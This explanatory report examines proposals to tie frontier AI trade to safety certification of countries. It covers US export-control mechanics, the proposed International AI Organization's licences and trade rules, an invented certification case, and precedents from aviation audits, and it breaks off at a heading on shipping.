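# Certifying countries and controlling exports: how access to frontier AI markets could depend on safety compliance

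## Export controls, market access and certification: the basic terms

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology leave a country. Governments have used such laws for decades to keep weapons, and the means of making them, from particular buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence. Several proposals would use export controls differently, allowing a country to trade freely in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models, able to pose serious risks to public safety) only if its laws and regulators met an agreed safety standard.

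Conditional market access is permission to buy or sell across a border that depends on meeting a stated requirement. A government can impose the requirement through export controls, which limit what its own firms sell abroad, or through import restrictions, which limit what foreign firms sell at home. Certification schemes for AI would use both. The United States has the most elaborate export controls on AI hardware, so its system is a useful example.

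### How an export licence works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences, tells exporters to establish five facts about a sale: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern these sales, and the Bureau's *Steps for Using the EAR* gives the order in which an exporter works through the rules.

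Suppose an American company wants to ship servers full of AI chips to a data-centre operator abroad. It first checks whether US export rules cover the item. They cover nearly everything in the United States and nearly everything of US origin anywhere in the world, but not published software or technology. Next, the company finds the item's entry on the Commerce Control List, where data-centre AI chips have the code 3A090. Many entries on the list concern dual-use items, which have both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones. Items that the rules cover but the list leaves out are classed as EAR99. These are mostly low-technology consumer goods and often need no licence.

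Each entry lists one or more reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology or anti-terrorism. The company looks up those reasons on the Country Chart, a table of countries and reasons for control. An X in the cell for a country and a reason means the company needs a licence for that destination. Some entries specify the destinations directly instead of using the chart, often by referring to Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

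A sale can need a licence because of the end user (whoever finally receives the item) or the end use (what they do with it), even when the item is not on the control list and its destination would not otherwise require a licence. An exporter that goes ahead with a sale knowing that a violation is about to occur commits a violation itself. If a sale needs a licence, the company first checks for a licence exception, a standing permission for sales that meet stated conditions. Exceptions generally can't be used when the end user or end use is the reason a licence is needed. If no exception is available, the company must apply for a licence and follow its terms. Diversion means moving an item to a user or country that the licence does not allow.

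None of the five facts concerns how the destination regulates AI. A country normally enters the calculation through its row in a chart or its membership in a group, and passing an excellent AI safety law would not by itself change that placement.

### How American rules follow goods abroad

A licence requirement can still apply after the first sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines a re-export as a shipment of a covered item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer as a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. Either can need permission, just as the original export did. A foreign firm that bought its chips lawfully may therefore need a new licence before passing them to another company in the same country.

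The rules also cover goods that have never been in the United States, for example because of the American parts they contain. A foreign-made machine generally comes under the rules if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is going to Cuba or to a country the United States lists as a supporter of terrorism. For some sensitive goods, any American content is enough.

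The other route, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how a factory made the item and can apply even when there is nothing American inside it. For advanced chips it works in two steps:

1. The item must be an advanced chip, or a computer or component containing one, that is the direct product of listed US technology or software. It also qualifies if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product, or from a plant with a "major component" that is. A major component means equipment essential to production, and testing equipment counts.
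2. The exporter must know that the item is going to one of the destinations in the rule. For advanced chips, that is any location worldwide.

A chip that a European firm designs and a Taiwanese factory makes can fall under American law because of one machine in the factory. The exporter then has to check the control list, the destination and the customer, as an American seller would, to determine whether the sale needs a licence.

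This legal reach does not guarantee physical access. American officials may carry out checks abroad before and after a shipment, but under the regulations they must respect the host country's laws as far as possible. A host government that opposes the checks can make them very difficult.

An export control is unilateral when one state imposes it alone, as the United States did with its chip rules of October 2022. It is plurilateral when a few states adopt matching rules. Japan added advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, to its own control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed in September 2024. A control is multilateral when it rests on a wider agreement, as in the four supplier regimes. These are informal groups of exporting states that agree on what to control and apply the controls through their own laws.

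One plurilateral measure comes close to certifying countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*, a rule on semiconductor, quantum and additive-manufacturing items, created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls. Easier trade thus depends on another country's law, but only on its export law, and the United States alone judges whether that law is equivalent.

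### What crosses the border

Trade in frontier AI takes five forms, and border officials can do something about only some of them.

| What a foreign buyer gets | How it travels | Can a customs officer stop it? | Who else can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | In crates, alone or inside servers | Yes | The chip maker or distributor |
| Rented computing power | It does not travel; the customer logs in to chips that stay where they are | No | The data-centre operator |
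| Model weights (the trained parameters) | As a file, usually over a network | Only on a physical drive, and then mostly by luck | The developer that holds the file |
| Answers from a hosted model | As text, code or images over a network | No | The company that hosts the model |
| Products with AI inside | As goods, or as downloads and updates | Goods only, and the officer cannot see which model is inside | The importer or a product regulator |

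Renting computing power, also called remote access, lets a customer use chips in another country without importing them. The EAR definition of an export covers shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States and releasing technology to a foreigner, but it does not mention running a program on a chip that stays where it is. The rules on end use and on the conduct of American citizens and firms can still apply to some rentals, but they depend on the operator knowing what its customer is doing.

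Model weights are difficult to control for a different reason. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters for anyone to copy and run, and the EAR does not cover published technology. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a control-list entry for the private weights of certain advanced models. The agency announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the package that included this entry, but the regulations still contained a matching foreign direct product rule in April 2026. Even if the agency enforced the rule, it would have to do so through the few companies that hold the files, because nobody inspects data at a border as they inspect freight.

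Import restrictions would mostly have to deal with AI in the form of products. A customs officer can hold back a car or a medical scanner that lacks the right certificate, but cannot tell from the box whether the product contains a model from an uncertified country or will start connecting to one over the internet after the next update.

### Why chips are the usual point of control

Chips are by far the easiest of the five forms to control. They are physical objects that have to be carried across borders, and officials can count them to check whether a data centre has more than its licence allowed. They also come from very few suppliers. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates most of the leading AI chips, including those of Nvidia, the largest designer. Three companies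 (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. A government that can influence these few firms can affect most of the world's supply of AI chips, which is not true of software.

American rules make direct use of this concentration by placing a duty on chip factories that is practical only where there are few of them to supervise. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, a factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is controlled under the AI entry. It can drop the presumption if an approved or authorised designer attests that the chip is too weak for that entry, or if the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and the factory or an approved packaging firm confirms it.

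Counting chips needs a unit, because one new chip can do the work of many old ones. The American unit is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add calculations, in trillions per second. TPP is MacTOPS doubled, because industry counts each such calculation as two operations, then multiplied by bit length, the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length offsets that advantage. A chip doing 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers therefore has the same TPP as one doing 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Both come to 4,800, the threshold in the main part of the AI-chip entry as of January 2025. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, for a TPP of about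 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

A second test covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine, if they have a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" (TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. Applicants for AI-chip licences must also add up the TPP of every chip in the shipment, according to the copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile, a trade-information site, carried in August 2026. The total for a thousand H100s would be about 15.8 million.

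TPP measures only hardware, however, not the safety of what runs on it. The same thousand chips could train a carefully tested model or one built recklessly. Making trade depend on safety therefore requires other information about the buyer.

### What a certificate can be about

That source could be certification. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) defines it as an attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. In its scheme, the applicant controls the object to be certified and seeks the certificate, the assessor examines the object, the certifier issues the certificate, and the audience relies on it. One body may fill several of these roles, but an applicant that certifies itself has a conflict of interest.

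In AI trade, at least five kinds of things could be certified, and a certificate for one is little evidence about the others. A model's certificate would record how it performed in tests. A firm's certificate would cover its management, such as who signs off on a release or how it handles incidents. A data centre's certificate would cover who can use the machines and how well the operator guards them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) already provides for something close to this by allowing individual data centres to be approved to receive advanced chips. A chip's certificate might contain only an attested TPP figure.

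Countries can also be certified, though the definition that Cihon and colleagues use does not include them. Jurisdictional certification is a finding by an outside body that a country's rules and regulators, not a single firm or product, meet an agreed standard. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO), which does not exist, to make such findings. A government would apply for certification and would also decide how much of its own administration the assessor could see.

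Cihon and colleagues describe two ways in which certification fails, and both apply to countries. In the first, the certificate does not match the facts. For example, a certified state could have an exemplary AI law but a regulator with no staff to apply it. In the second, the state meets the criteria, but the criteria do not serve the goal, as when a regulator enforces a standard that does not make dangerous models any safer. To prevent the first failure, the literature they review recommends repeated assessment by independent assessors who gather their own evidence, and a heavy penalty for failing. A trade restriction would certainly be a heavy penalty, but it is much less clear whether sovereign states would accept the assessments.

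There is some evidence that certification can change behaviour. Studies of ISO 14001, an environmental-management standard for organisations, found that certified companies were more likely to have the practices it covers, and that companies with those practices had better environmental records. These are correlations, and some certified companies may have been better run to begin with. The studies are also only weak evidence that certification would change how governments behave.

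### What the restriction is for

Governments restrict trade in AI for reasons that call for different rules. One reason is to deny a rival the technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cited China's military modernisation to justify the first chip rules. The Bureau's later *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* aimed to "impair the capability" of certain destinations and entities to make advanced chips. Such a restriction works if the target ends up with less capability, so it need not include any condition that the target could meet.

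Another reason is to prevent theft or diversion. The seller is willing for the buyer to have the chips, as long as they stay with that buyer and don't reach a hostile military. The natural conditions therefore concern custody, such as physical security, customer screening and regular reports. A data centre could meet all of these conditions even if its customers trained models without any safety testing.

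The proposals to certify countries have a third aim, which is to induce safer conduct. This requires that the target country know the standard in advance, be able to show that it complies, and be freed from the restriction once it does. A government has little reason to improve its regulation if it suspects that the real purpose is to hold it back and that compliance will only bring a new demand. This is a problem for any scheme that borrows the existing chip controls, which were openly designed to keep certain countries behind. It is also the best argument for having compliance judged by a body that does not belong to the country selling the chips.

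## The proposal to certify countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and ten colleagues from universities, research institutes and Microsoft set out the fullest plan for certifying countries in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They feared a race to the bottom in which governments weaken their rules because strict regulation of AI firms could drive business to other countries. Certifying companies would do little to prevent this, because governments set the rules.

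The International AI Organization (IAIO) would act as both standards body and certifier. It would write minimum requirements for national regulation of AI, then judge whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. The IAIO itself would impose no penalties. Instead, each participating country's trade law would restrict dealings with countries that lack a certificate. This division of labour comes from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering.

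The proposal focuses on frontier AI and threats to public safety, where its authors expect governments to agree most easily. Governments disagree about privacy, for instance, but few want a model that helps people build weapons.

### The trade rules behind the certificate

Under the import rule, a participating country would admit an AI product, whoever sold it, only if every country in its AI supply chain held a certificate. A translation device assembled in a certified country would be refused if it ran on a model trained in an uncertified country.

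The export rule would stop participants from sending AI inputs (such as specialised chips), models and products to uncertified countries. A certificate would probably be necessary but not sufficient for receiving these exports, because governments already restrict AI hardware for other reasons. The United States could still refuse advanced chips to a certified China on military grounds. A government that expected such a refusal would see only one benefit in certification, a market for its own AI products.

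*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a "basic" and a "strong" version of the plan. In the basic version, each participant chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. In the strong version, a country must write the import and export restrictions into its law before it can be certified.

The strong version is meant to stop governments from leaving enforcement to one another. A government that punishes a rule-breaker loses trade and goodwill, so each would rather let others do it, and often nobody does. If enforcement is a condition of certification, it happens by default, and governments that wanted to avoid it would have to agree to change the rules.

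Trager and colleagues note that a stronger agreement takes more political will to launch, and that if one large market left, the others could drop the clause or leave altogether, one after another. At the start, when few countries hold certificates, the clause would also require members to cut off everyone else, including allies. If "inputs" covered chip-making equipment, a founding group without Taiwan would have to stop supplying the factories that make most of the world's AI chips. Trager and colleagues suggest a lead time before the clause applies, which would help only if the main supplier countries joined during that time.

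### Three licences

A certificate has to be about something, and Trager and colleagues sketch a standard under which each country would run three kinds of licence.

The model licence would cover the development and release of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The proposal's example is 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Before training, the firm would tell its national regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use, and the firm or an outside tester would assess the risks. The regulator would need technical means to check that training took place on the declared hardware. After release, the regulator would oversee access to the model, including protection against copying and dangerous modification.

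The firm licence would cover companies that train models using more than a certain amount of computation. To get one, a company would have to show that its systems were secure, that it had obeyed earlier rules and that it followed official guidance on sharing models. The proposal leaves open whether anyone may publish the weights of a frontier model, so that guidance would have to settle the question.

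The data-centre licence would apply above a certain capacity, for example 1,000 data-centre chips. An operator would have to account for every such chip it bought, protect the models on its machines from theft, and report customers who were training frontier models. It could not rent computing power to an unlicensed AI firm or for an unlicensed project. The data-centre licence would therefore help enforce the other two, because a firm that skipped its own licence would still need somewhere to train its models.

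The example threshold of 10^24 FLOP was low even in 2023. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the threshold. Lawmakers have since set higher thresholds, at 10^25 in the European Union and 10^26 in California and South Korea. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a developer as at the frontier only if it has trained a model at 10^26 or above. According to published estimates, neither Mistral in France nor Cohere in Canada has done so. A licence requirement at 10^24 would now cover many models well behind the leaders.

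The two examples were consistent, since a thousand Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would perform 10^24 operations in about a month. A run of 10^26 operations in the same time would take a hundred thousand of them. Newer chips are faster, so a chip count also goes out of date, and Trager and colleagues suggest that a regulator might measure a data centre's total speed instead.

It is not clear that the threshold should rise, though. As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of capability. A threshold meant to catch models that pose a particular danger should therefore fall over time, while one meant to catch only the leading models should rise. The paper says that the number would need adjusting, but the IAIO would first have to decide which kind of threshold it wanted.

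### Who would see the firms' secrets

A thorough check of a frontier model can involve examining its internal parameters and the details of its training, which rival firms and governments want. Trager and colleagues would therefore keep international inspectors away from the leading firms. American officials would examine American firms, Chinese officials would examine Chinese firms, and the IAIO would examine the officials' work. Trager and colleagues call the national regulator a "firewall". The worry has a precedent, since states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to learn technological secrets.

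The firewall has a gap, because writing good standards can require secret knowledge. Suppose an American firm finds a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computation. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP should drop to 10^24 for models trained that way, but the American regulator could hardly explain the change without revealing that the method exists.

Trager and colleagues offer several remedies that they expect to ease the problem but not solve it. After the Gulf War exposed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA began to use intelligence from member states, which it protected with confidentiality agreements, restricted access and private briefings for its director general. The IAIO could do the same. It could also consider a standard that a state recommended without giving reasons, though other states would find it less persuasive. Failing that, a leading state could keep its own stricter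 standards and run its own checks on foreign regulators. Some tests require little secret information, such as testing whether a model will explain how to carry out a terrorist attack.

Many small countries could not afford a regulator able to inspect an AI firm. At a government's request, the IAIO would lend its own monitors to check firms and data centres in that country, and the government would remain responsible for fines and other penalties. This arrangement would save money and might speed up a country's entry into the market.

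It would also create a conflict of interest. The IAIO would certify oversight in which its own staff did the technical work, so an adverse finding might amount to a criticism of its own monitors. Trager and colleagues put monitoring and certification in separate branches, with staff elected for limited terms and regional quotas, but both branches would still answer to the same governing body.

### Who would sit on the board

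Under the proposal, the IAIO's board would include states with frontier AI industries, states without them, technical experts and civil society. The model for the leading states' seats is again the IAEA, which reserves board seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If the IAIO did the same for AI, those seats would change hands as national industries advanced or fell behind.

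They are less certain what legal form the IAIO should take. It could be a United Nations agency, an independent non-profit organisation or a partnership of governments and private bodies. They lean towards a non-profit, partly because the permanent members of the Security Council have more divergent interests in AI than they had in nuclear power or aviation. A private body can also move faster, but it would find it harder to persuade governments that it had the right to judge them.

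The board's voting rule may matter more than which countries sit on it. Trager and colleagues mention weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus as ways to keep powerful states involved, but don't choose among them. If the board had to decide on certificates by consensus, a member could block the loss of its own certificate. If a majority could decide, the United States and China would each have to accept that other countries' votes might close markets to its firms.

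### Why the plan leaves out military AI

The plan covers all AI except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. The authors give three reasons for focusing on civilian AI. First, private firms lead the field. American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the US government, by one estimate the authors cite. Second, governments were already discussing civilian rules. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, so civilian safety should not have to wait for it. The authors hope that monitoring methods tested on civilian AI could later help with military systems.

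Exempting military projects makes the plan much easier to negotiate, but a state could avoid a licence by moving a project into its defence ministry and continuing the same work on the same chips. Such exemptions are already common. The EU's AI Act excludes systems marketed solely for military or national-security use, and South Korea's AI law allows a presidential decree to define the national-security exemption. A certifier would at least need to know how many of a country's chips were used in exempt projects, but defence ministries would be very reluctant to disclose this.

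### Other institutions that could do the job

Trager and colleagues compare their plan with four others that often come up in debates on AI. Three are named after existing bodies: the IAEA; CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments.

| Model | Main task | Who checks compliance | What follows a breach |
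|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO | Certify national regulation | The IAIO audits countries; national regulators inspect firms | Certified countries restrict trade |
| An IAEA for AI | Inspect AI activity directly | International inspectors | Referral to the UN Security Council |
| A CERN for AI | Pool research on AI or its safety | Nobody | Nothing |
| An IPCC for AI | Review evidence and build agreement on risks | Nobody | Nothing |
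| A closed club | Set standards among allies | The members | Whatever the members agree |

An IAEA for AI would be the most intrusive option. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA verifies the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, but an AI equivalent would have to inspect the states leading in AI. Breaches would go to the UN Security Council, where five of the states most concerned have a veto. Trager and colleagues think this process is too political and too slow for such a fast-changing technology. An international laboratory or a scientific panel would not regulate anyone, so either could exist alongside the IAIO and supply it with evidence.

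The most similar alternative is a closed club of allies. Allies share secrets more readily and could start sooner, but outsiders would have less reason to accept rules they had no part in making. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan, that it could also begin with "just a few major players". An IAIO of that size would itself be a club, though one with published entry requirements. It would differ from a closed club only if countries outside the alliance could join by meeting those requirements.

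Other proposals would not certify countries. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), governments would license private regulators, and each AI company would choose one and gain access to every jurisdiction that recognises that regulator. Under this system, the United States and China would not have to agree on technical standards. Countries already accept one another's accredited testers and certifiers through networks that *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) would extend to AI.

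Both would spare companies some duplicate testing. But they depend on governments to require the certificates, and a government competing through lax rules may not. A company's certificate is also limited evidence of safety. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, attests that an organisation has an audited process for handling risks, not that its systems are safe. A country's certificate would be even less direct evidence, because it would attest that officials have a process for checking whether companies have such a process.

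### From application to expulsion: an invented case

Suppose a country called Norland has one AI firm and two large data centres. The northern one has 20,000 chips, used mainly by the firm. The southern one has 5,000, rented to customers at home and abroad. Norland wants to buy more chips and its firm wants to sell abroad, so the government applies for a certificate under the strong version of the plan.

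1. Norland passes a law that creates the three licences and bans AI trade with uncertified countries. It sets up a regulator with fifteen posts and borrows two IAIO monitors to help with technical checks.
2. It sends the IAIO the law, the regulator's budget, the licence files and a register of all 25,000 chips.
3. The auditors first compare the law with the standard. They then test whether it works in practice: they follow a few licences from application to decision, compare the register with the data centres' purchase records, and ask what the regulator did when a company broke the rules. They never see the firm's model weights.
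4. Norland gets its certificate. Certified countries may now buy its firm's products, and they may sell it chips unless some other export control forbids it.
5. Two years later, a foreign start-up without a licence trains a model in Norland. It splits the work between the data centres, at 6 × 10^23 FLOP in each, so that both jobs fall below the threshold of 10^24 although together they exceed it. Both operators report the unusually large jobs. By then eleven of the regulator's posts are vacant, and nobody puts the two reports side by side.
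6. The next audit turns this up. The start-up's evasion would not by itself cost Norland its certificate, since every country has law-breakers. The adverse finding is that the regulator had the evidence and did nothing. Norland promises to hire staff, fails to do so, and loses the certificate.

The IAIO has no power to switch anything off, so the model and the 25,000 chips remain in place. But the law changes in other countries, where chip makers can no longer ship to Norland and importers can no longer take products that contain its firm's models. Foreign customers leave the southern data centre, because a model trained there would fail the import test at home. Any certified country that kept trading as before would risk its own certificate.

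If a country fails certification, an AI firm there can suffer most even though it obeyed every rule. This is partly deliberate, because the risk of losing export sales gives firms a strong reason to lobby for a properly staffed regulator. It also gives their foreign competitors a reason to lobby for the country to fail.

Trager and colleagues leave much of this procedure open. They set no deadline for repairs, no right of appeal and no milder penalty than losing the certificate. They would require any AI used in developing a product to have been trained in a certified country, but do not say whether a model trained before Norland lost its certificate would still qualify. The answer could matter more than any other rule to a company already selling such a model.

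### Whether the United States, the EU and China have a regime to certify

As of late 2026, the United States has no such national regime. No federal law requires a licence to train a frontier model, run a frontier AI firm or operate a large data centre. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists Executive Order 14179 and the AI Action Plan, both from 2025, among the federal instruments in force. These two deal with deregulation, government purchasing, exports and data centres. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk-management framework is widely used but voluntary.

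Some states have gone further. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state law aimed at developers of frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but the law does not require any developer to get state approval before training or releasing a model. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes a Connecticut law, signed in June 2026, that creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to assess AI systems against goals set by the state.

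An international certifier could do little with either law, because California and Connecticut are not countries and neither can run American export policy. The United States would therefore fail the audit that the export rule is supposed to reward countries for passing, even though it has the strongest machinery for enforcing that rule. Under the strong version, other members would have to refuse AI products from American firms, which is hard to imagine at the start of any scheme.

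The EU comes closest to qualifying for certification. Its AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess risks, test their models and report serious incidents, and its AI Office can investigate and impose fines. But the Act does not require a licence before training or license data centres. It is also unclear who would apply for certification, because the AI Office supervises the models while member states issue export licences. The EU could pass the safety part of an audit and still depend on 27 governments for the trade part.

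China has something closer to a licence, though for a different purpose. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The measures also regulate political content. They set no training threshold and do not cover a model, however powerful, that a company develops without offering it to the public there. An auditor would look for rules that the state can enforce and that test for dangers to public safety. China can clearly enforce its rules, but they are a poor match for the proposed standard on safety testing.

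None of the three has the kind of licensing system that Trager and colleagues propose. Their scheme, they say, could work with many forms of regulation, so the IAIO could accept other means to the same result. It would then have to decide whether, for example, European fines after the fact are as good as a licence beforehand. That judgement would be much more open to dispute than a check on whether a law exists, and the countries with the most at stake would challenge it.

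### How close twenty middle powers are to a common standard

The scheme also needs members beyond the two countries that build most frontier models. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in nineteen countries and the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026. None of these "middle powers" hosts a frontier developer by the researchers' definition. The researchers searched the original legal texts for four things: assessment of large-scale risks, model testing, prohibitions with some means of detecting breaches, and reporting of serious incidents.

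The jurisdictions agree a good deal on paper, with sixteen of the twenty addressing at least three of the four areas. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of the 85 binding provisions. Ten jurisdictions do not have their own requirement to report serious incidents.

A certifier would look hardest at testing. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing, six of them binding. Two of the six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea, although the paper's abstract counts only the EU's. Ninety of the 136 let the party being checked do the checking itself. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests the models that companies choose to submit and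 cannot make the companies change anything.

The two jurisdictions with thresholds also disagree. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, but lets the developer argue otherwise. South Korea's class requires 10^26 FLOP, and the model must also be state of the art and able to cause severe harm. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but falls outside the Korean class. It would also have needed a licence under the 2023 example, whose threshold it exceeds several times over.

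Schwab and colleagues recorded what the texts require but did not record what officials do. They built their categories partly from EU law, and this method favours the EU. They also did not look for data-centre licences, which would probably be the most important part of a certificate for a country with data centres but no frontier developer.

Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to examine both a country's laws and how its companies behave, but Japan's case suggests that the two can lead to opposite conclusions. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". An auditor who looked for statutes would fail Japan, while one who looked at company behavior might pass it ahead of countries with stricter laws and weaker regulators.

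A second survey reached a similar result with different methods. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the certification plan, was one of the leaders of the programme behind it. Most of the countries had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report states firmly that its assessment should not be read as a judgement or ranking of any country, whereas an IAIO would have to publish such judgements and attach trade penalties to them.

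Governments are therefore not close to a common standard. They share terms for risk assessment, testing and reporting, and a modest first standard could probably use them. If the IAIO required countries to have binding duties on developers and a regulator with power to act, the EU might qualify, South Korea would meet part of the requirement, and most of the others would first have to pass a law.

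### Later versions and criticism

In a 2024 presentation, Harack kept the institutions and trade rules of the 2023 version. He stressed that the scheme would not need a treaty, because national laws could refer to the IAIO's findings much as they refer to other technical standards.

The most relevant criticism concerns international AI agreements in general. Schwab and colleagues summarise two versions of it. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. He thinks other countries should focus on how people use AI within their borders. Researchers at Chatham House, a British policy institute, see three obstacles: private firms hold the data on what models can do, rivalry between the great powers rules out binding commitments, and international institutions cannot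 enforce anything. They expect serious coordination only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only where it can build on existing institutions.

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed partial answers to much of this. National regulators would get the data from the firms, and national trade laws would provide the enforcement that international bodies lack. A few states could begin without the rest, and others would join to keep access to those states' markets.

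The last answer is the weakest. It works if the founders' markets are too large for outsiders to give up, and if the founders can manage without the outsiders. A group without the United States would be threatening to cut itself off from the source of most of the leading models and chips. A narrower version of Leicht's objection therefore still holds, because the plan needs the US government to want it, even though it does not need a treaty that binds the United States.

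The timetable was also optimistic. The authors hoped that governments would launch the process at a global summit and agree on the regime's structure within six months. Britain held the first AI safety summit in November 2023, but nearly three years later no government has set up an IAIO.

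## How audits of states work in aviation, shipping and finance

Trager and colleagues modelled country certification on three bodies: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which covers shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. All three judge how well governments regulate an industry, but a bad judgement leads to lost business in very different ways. In aviation and shipping, most of the pressure comes from national authorities' own checks rather than the international audit.

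### Aviation: ICAO audits and American ratings

ICAO, a United Nations agency, writes minimum safety standards for international flights. The Chicago Convention of 1944 obliges a country to recognise another's aircraft and pilot certificates only if the issuing country's requirements meet those standards. For decades no international body checked systematically whether they did. ICAO made its safety audits mandatory in 1999.

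The auditors work through several hundred questions about a country's aviation law, its regulator's staff and powers, and how the regulator licenses and inspects airlines. They then calculate a score:

effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

The world average score has been around 70%, and a low score carries no penalty. If a regulator lets an airline or airport operate below the minimum standards and the risk is immediate, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" and warns other governments. It publishes the finding if the country does not fix the problem in time. ICAO cannot ban anyone from flying, so each government decides how to respond to the warning.

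Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run its own assessments of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. It sends its own assessors but uses the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Category 1 means a country meets those standards. Category 2, as the FAA explained when it downgraded Costa Rica, means the country lacks the necessary laws or its regulator falls short in areas such as expertise, trained staff, record-keeping or inspections. The FAA is rating the government, so a well-run airline can suffer for its regulator's failings.

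### What the Mexican downgrade forbade

Mexico's downgrade restricted its airlines' access to the United States but did not end it. The FAA reviewed the Mexican regulator between October 2020 and February 2021, according to The Points Guy, a travel site, and moved the country to Category 2 that May. According to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021), Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican-operated flights under their own names and flight codes.

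AIN's *FAA Downgrades Mexico’s Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021) reported that after the downgrade Delta had to take its code off Aeromexico's flights, but Aeromexico could keep its code on Delta's. NBAA (2021), the American business-aviation association, warned that Mexican charter companies without a particular US certificate could not fly to the United States at all until Mexico regained its rating. American operators flying to Mexico faced no new restriction.

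This gave American airlines an advantage. ch-aviation's *FAA downgrades Mexico to Category 2* (2021) counted about 404,000 seats on sale between the two countries in the week after the downgrade. American, United and Delta together held 49%, and Volaris, a Mexican budget airline, held 13.5%. The American airlines could add flights, but Volaris could not. This doesn't show that the FAA acted for commercial reasons, and Delta itself stood to lose from the downgrade because it owned 49% of Aeromexico, according to Travel Weekly's *FAA downgrades Mexico civil aviation authority's safety rating*. But the country that judged Mexico was also home to Mexican airlines' main competitors, a conflict of interest that an international certifier would avoid.

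Mexico took almost 28 months to recover its safety rating, compared with about four after its 2010 downgrade. *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023) describes how the FAA repeatedly sent experts to help the Mexican regulator during those 28 months. The penalty was mild enough to last that long without cutting Mexico and the United States off from each other. An AI certifier could similarly freeze new chip sales while leaving existing contracts in force, as a step short of withdrawing the certificate.

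The audits' effect on safety is harder to determine. The rate of fatal accidents per flight has fallen greatly since 1999, but over the same years manufacturers built safer aircraft and airlines improved their training. Countries with strong regulators also tend to be richer and to have newer fleets. Simply comparing audit scores with accident rates would therefore attribute some of the effects of these other differences to the audits.

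### Shipping: how ports judge a flag

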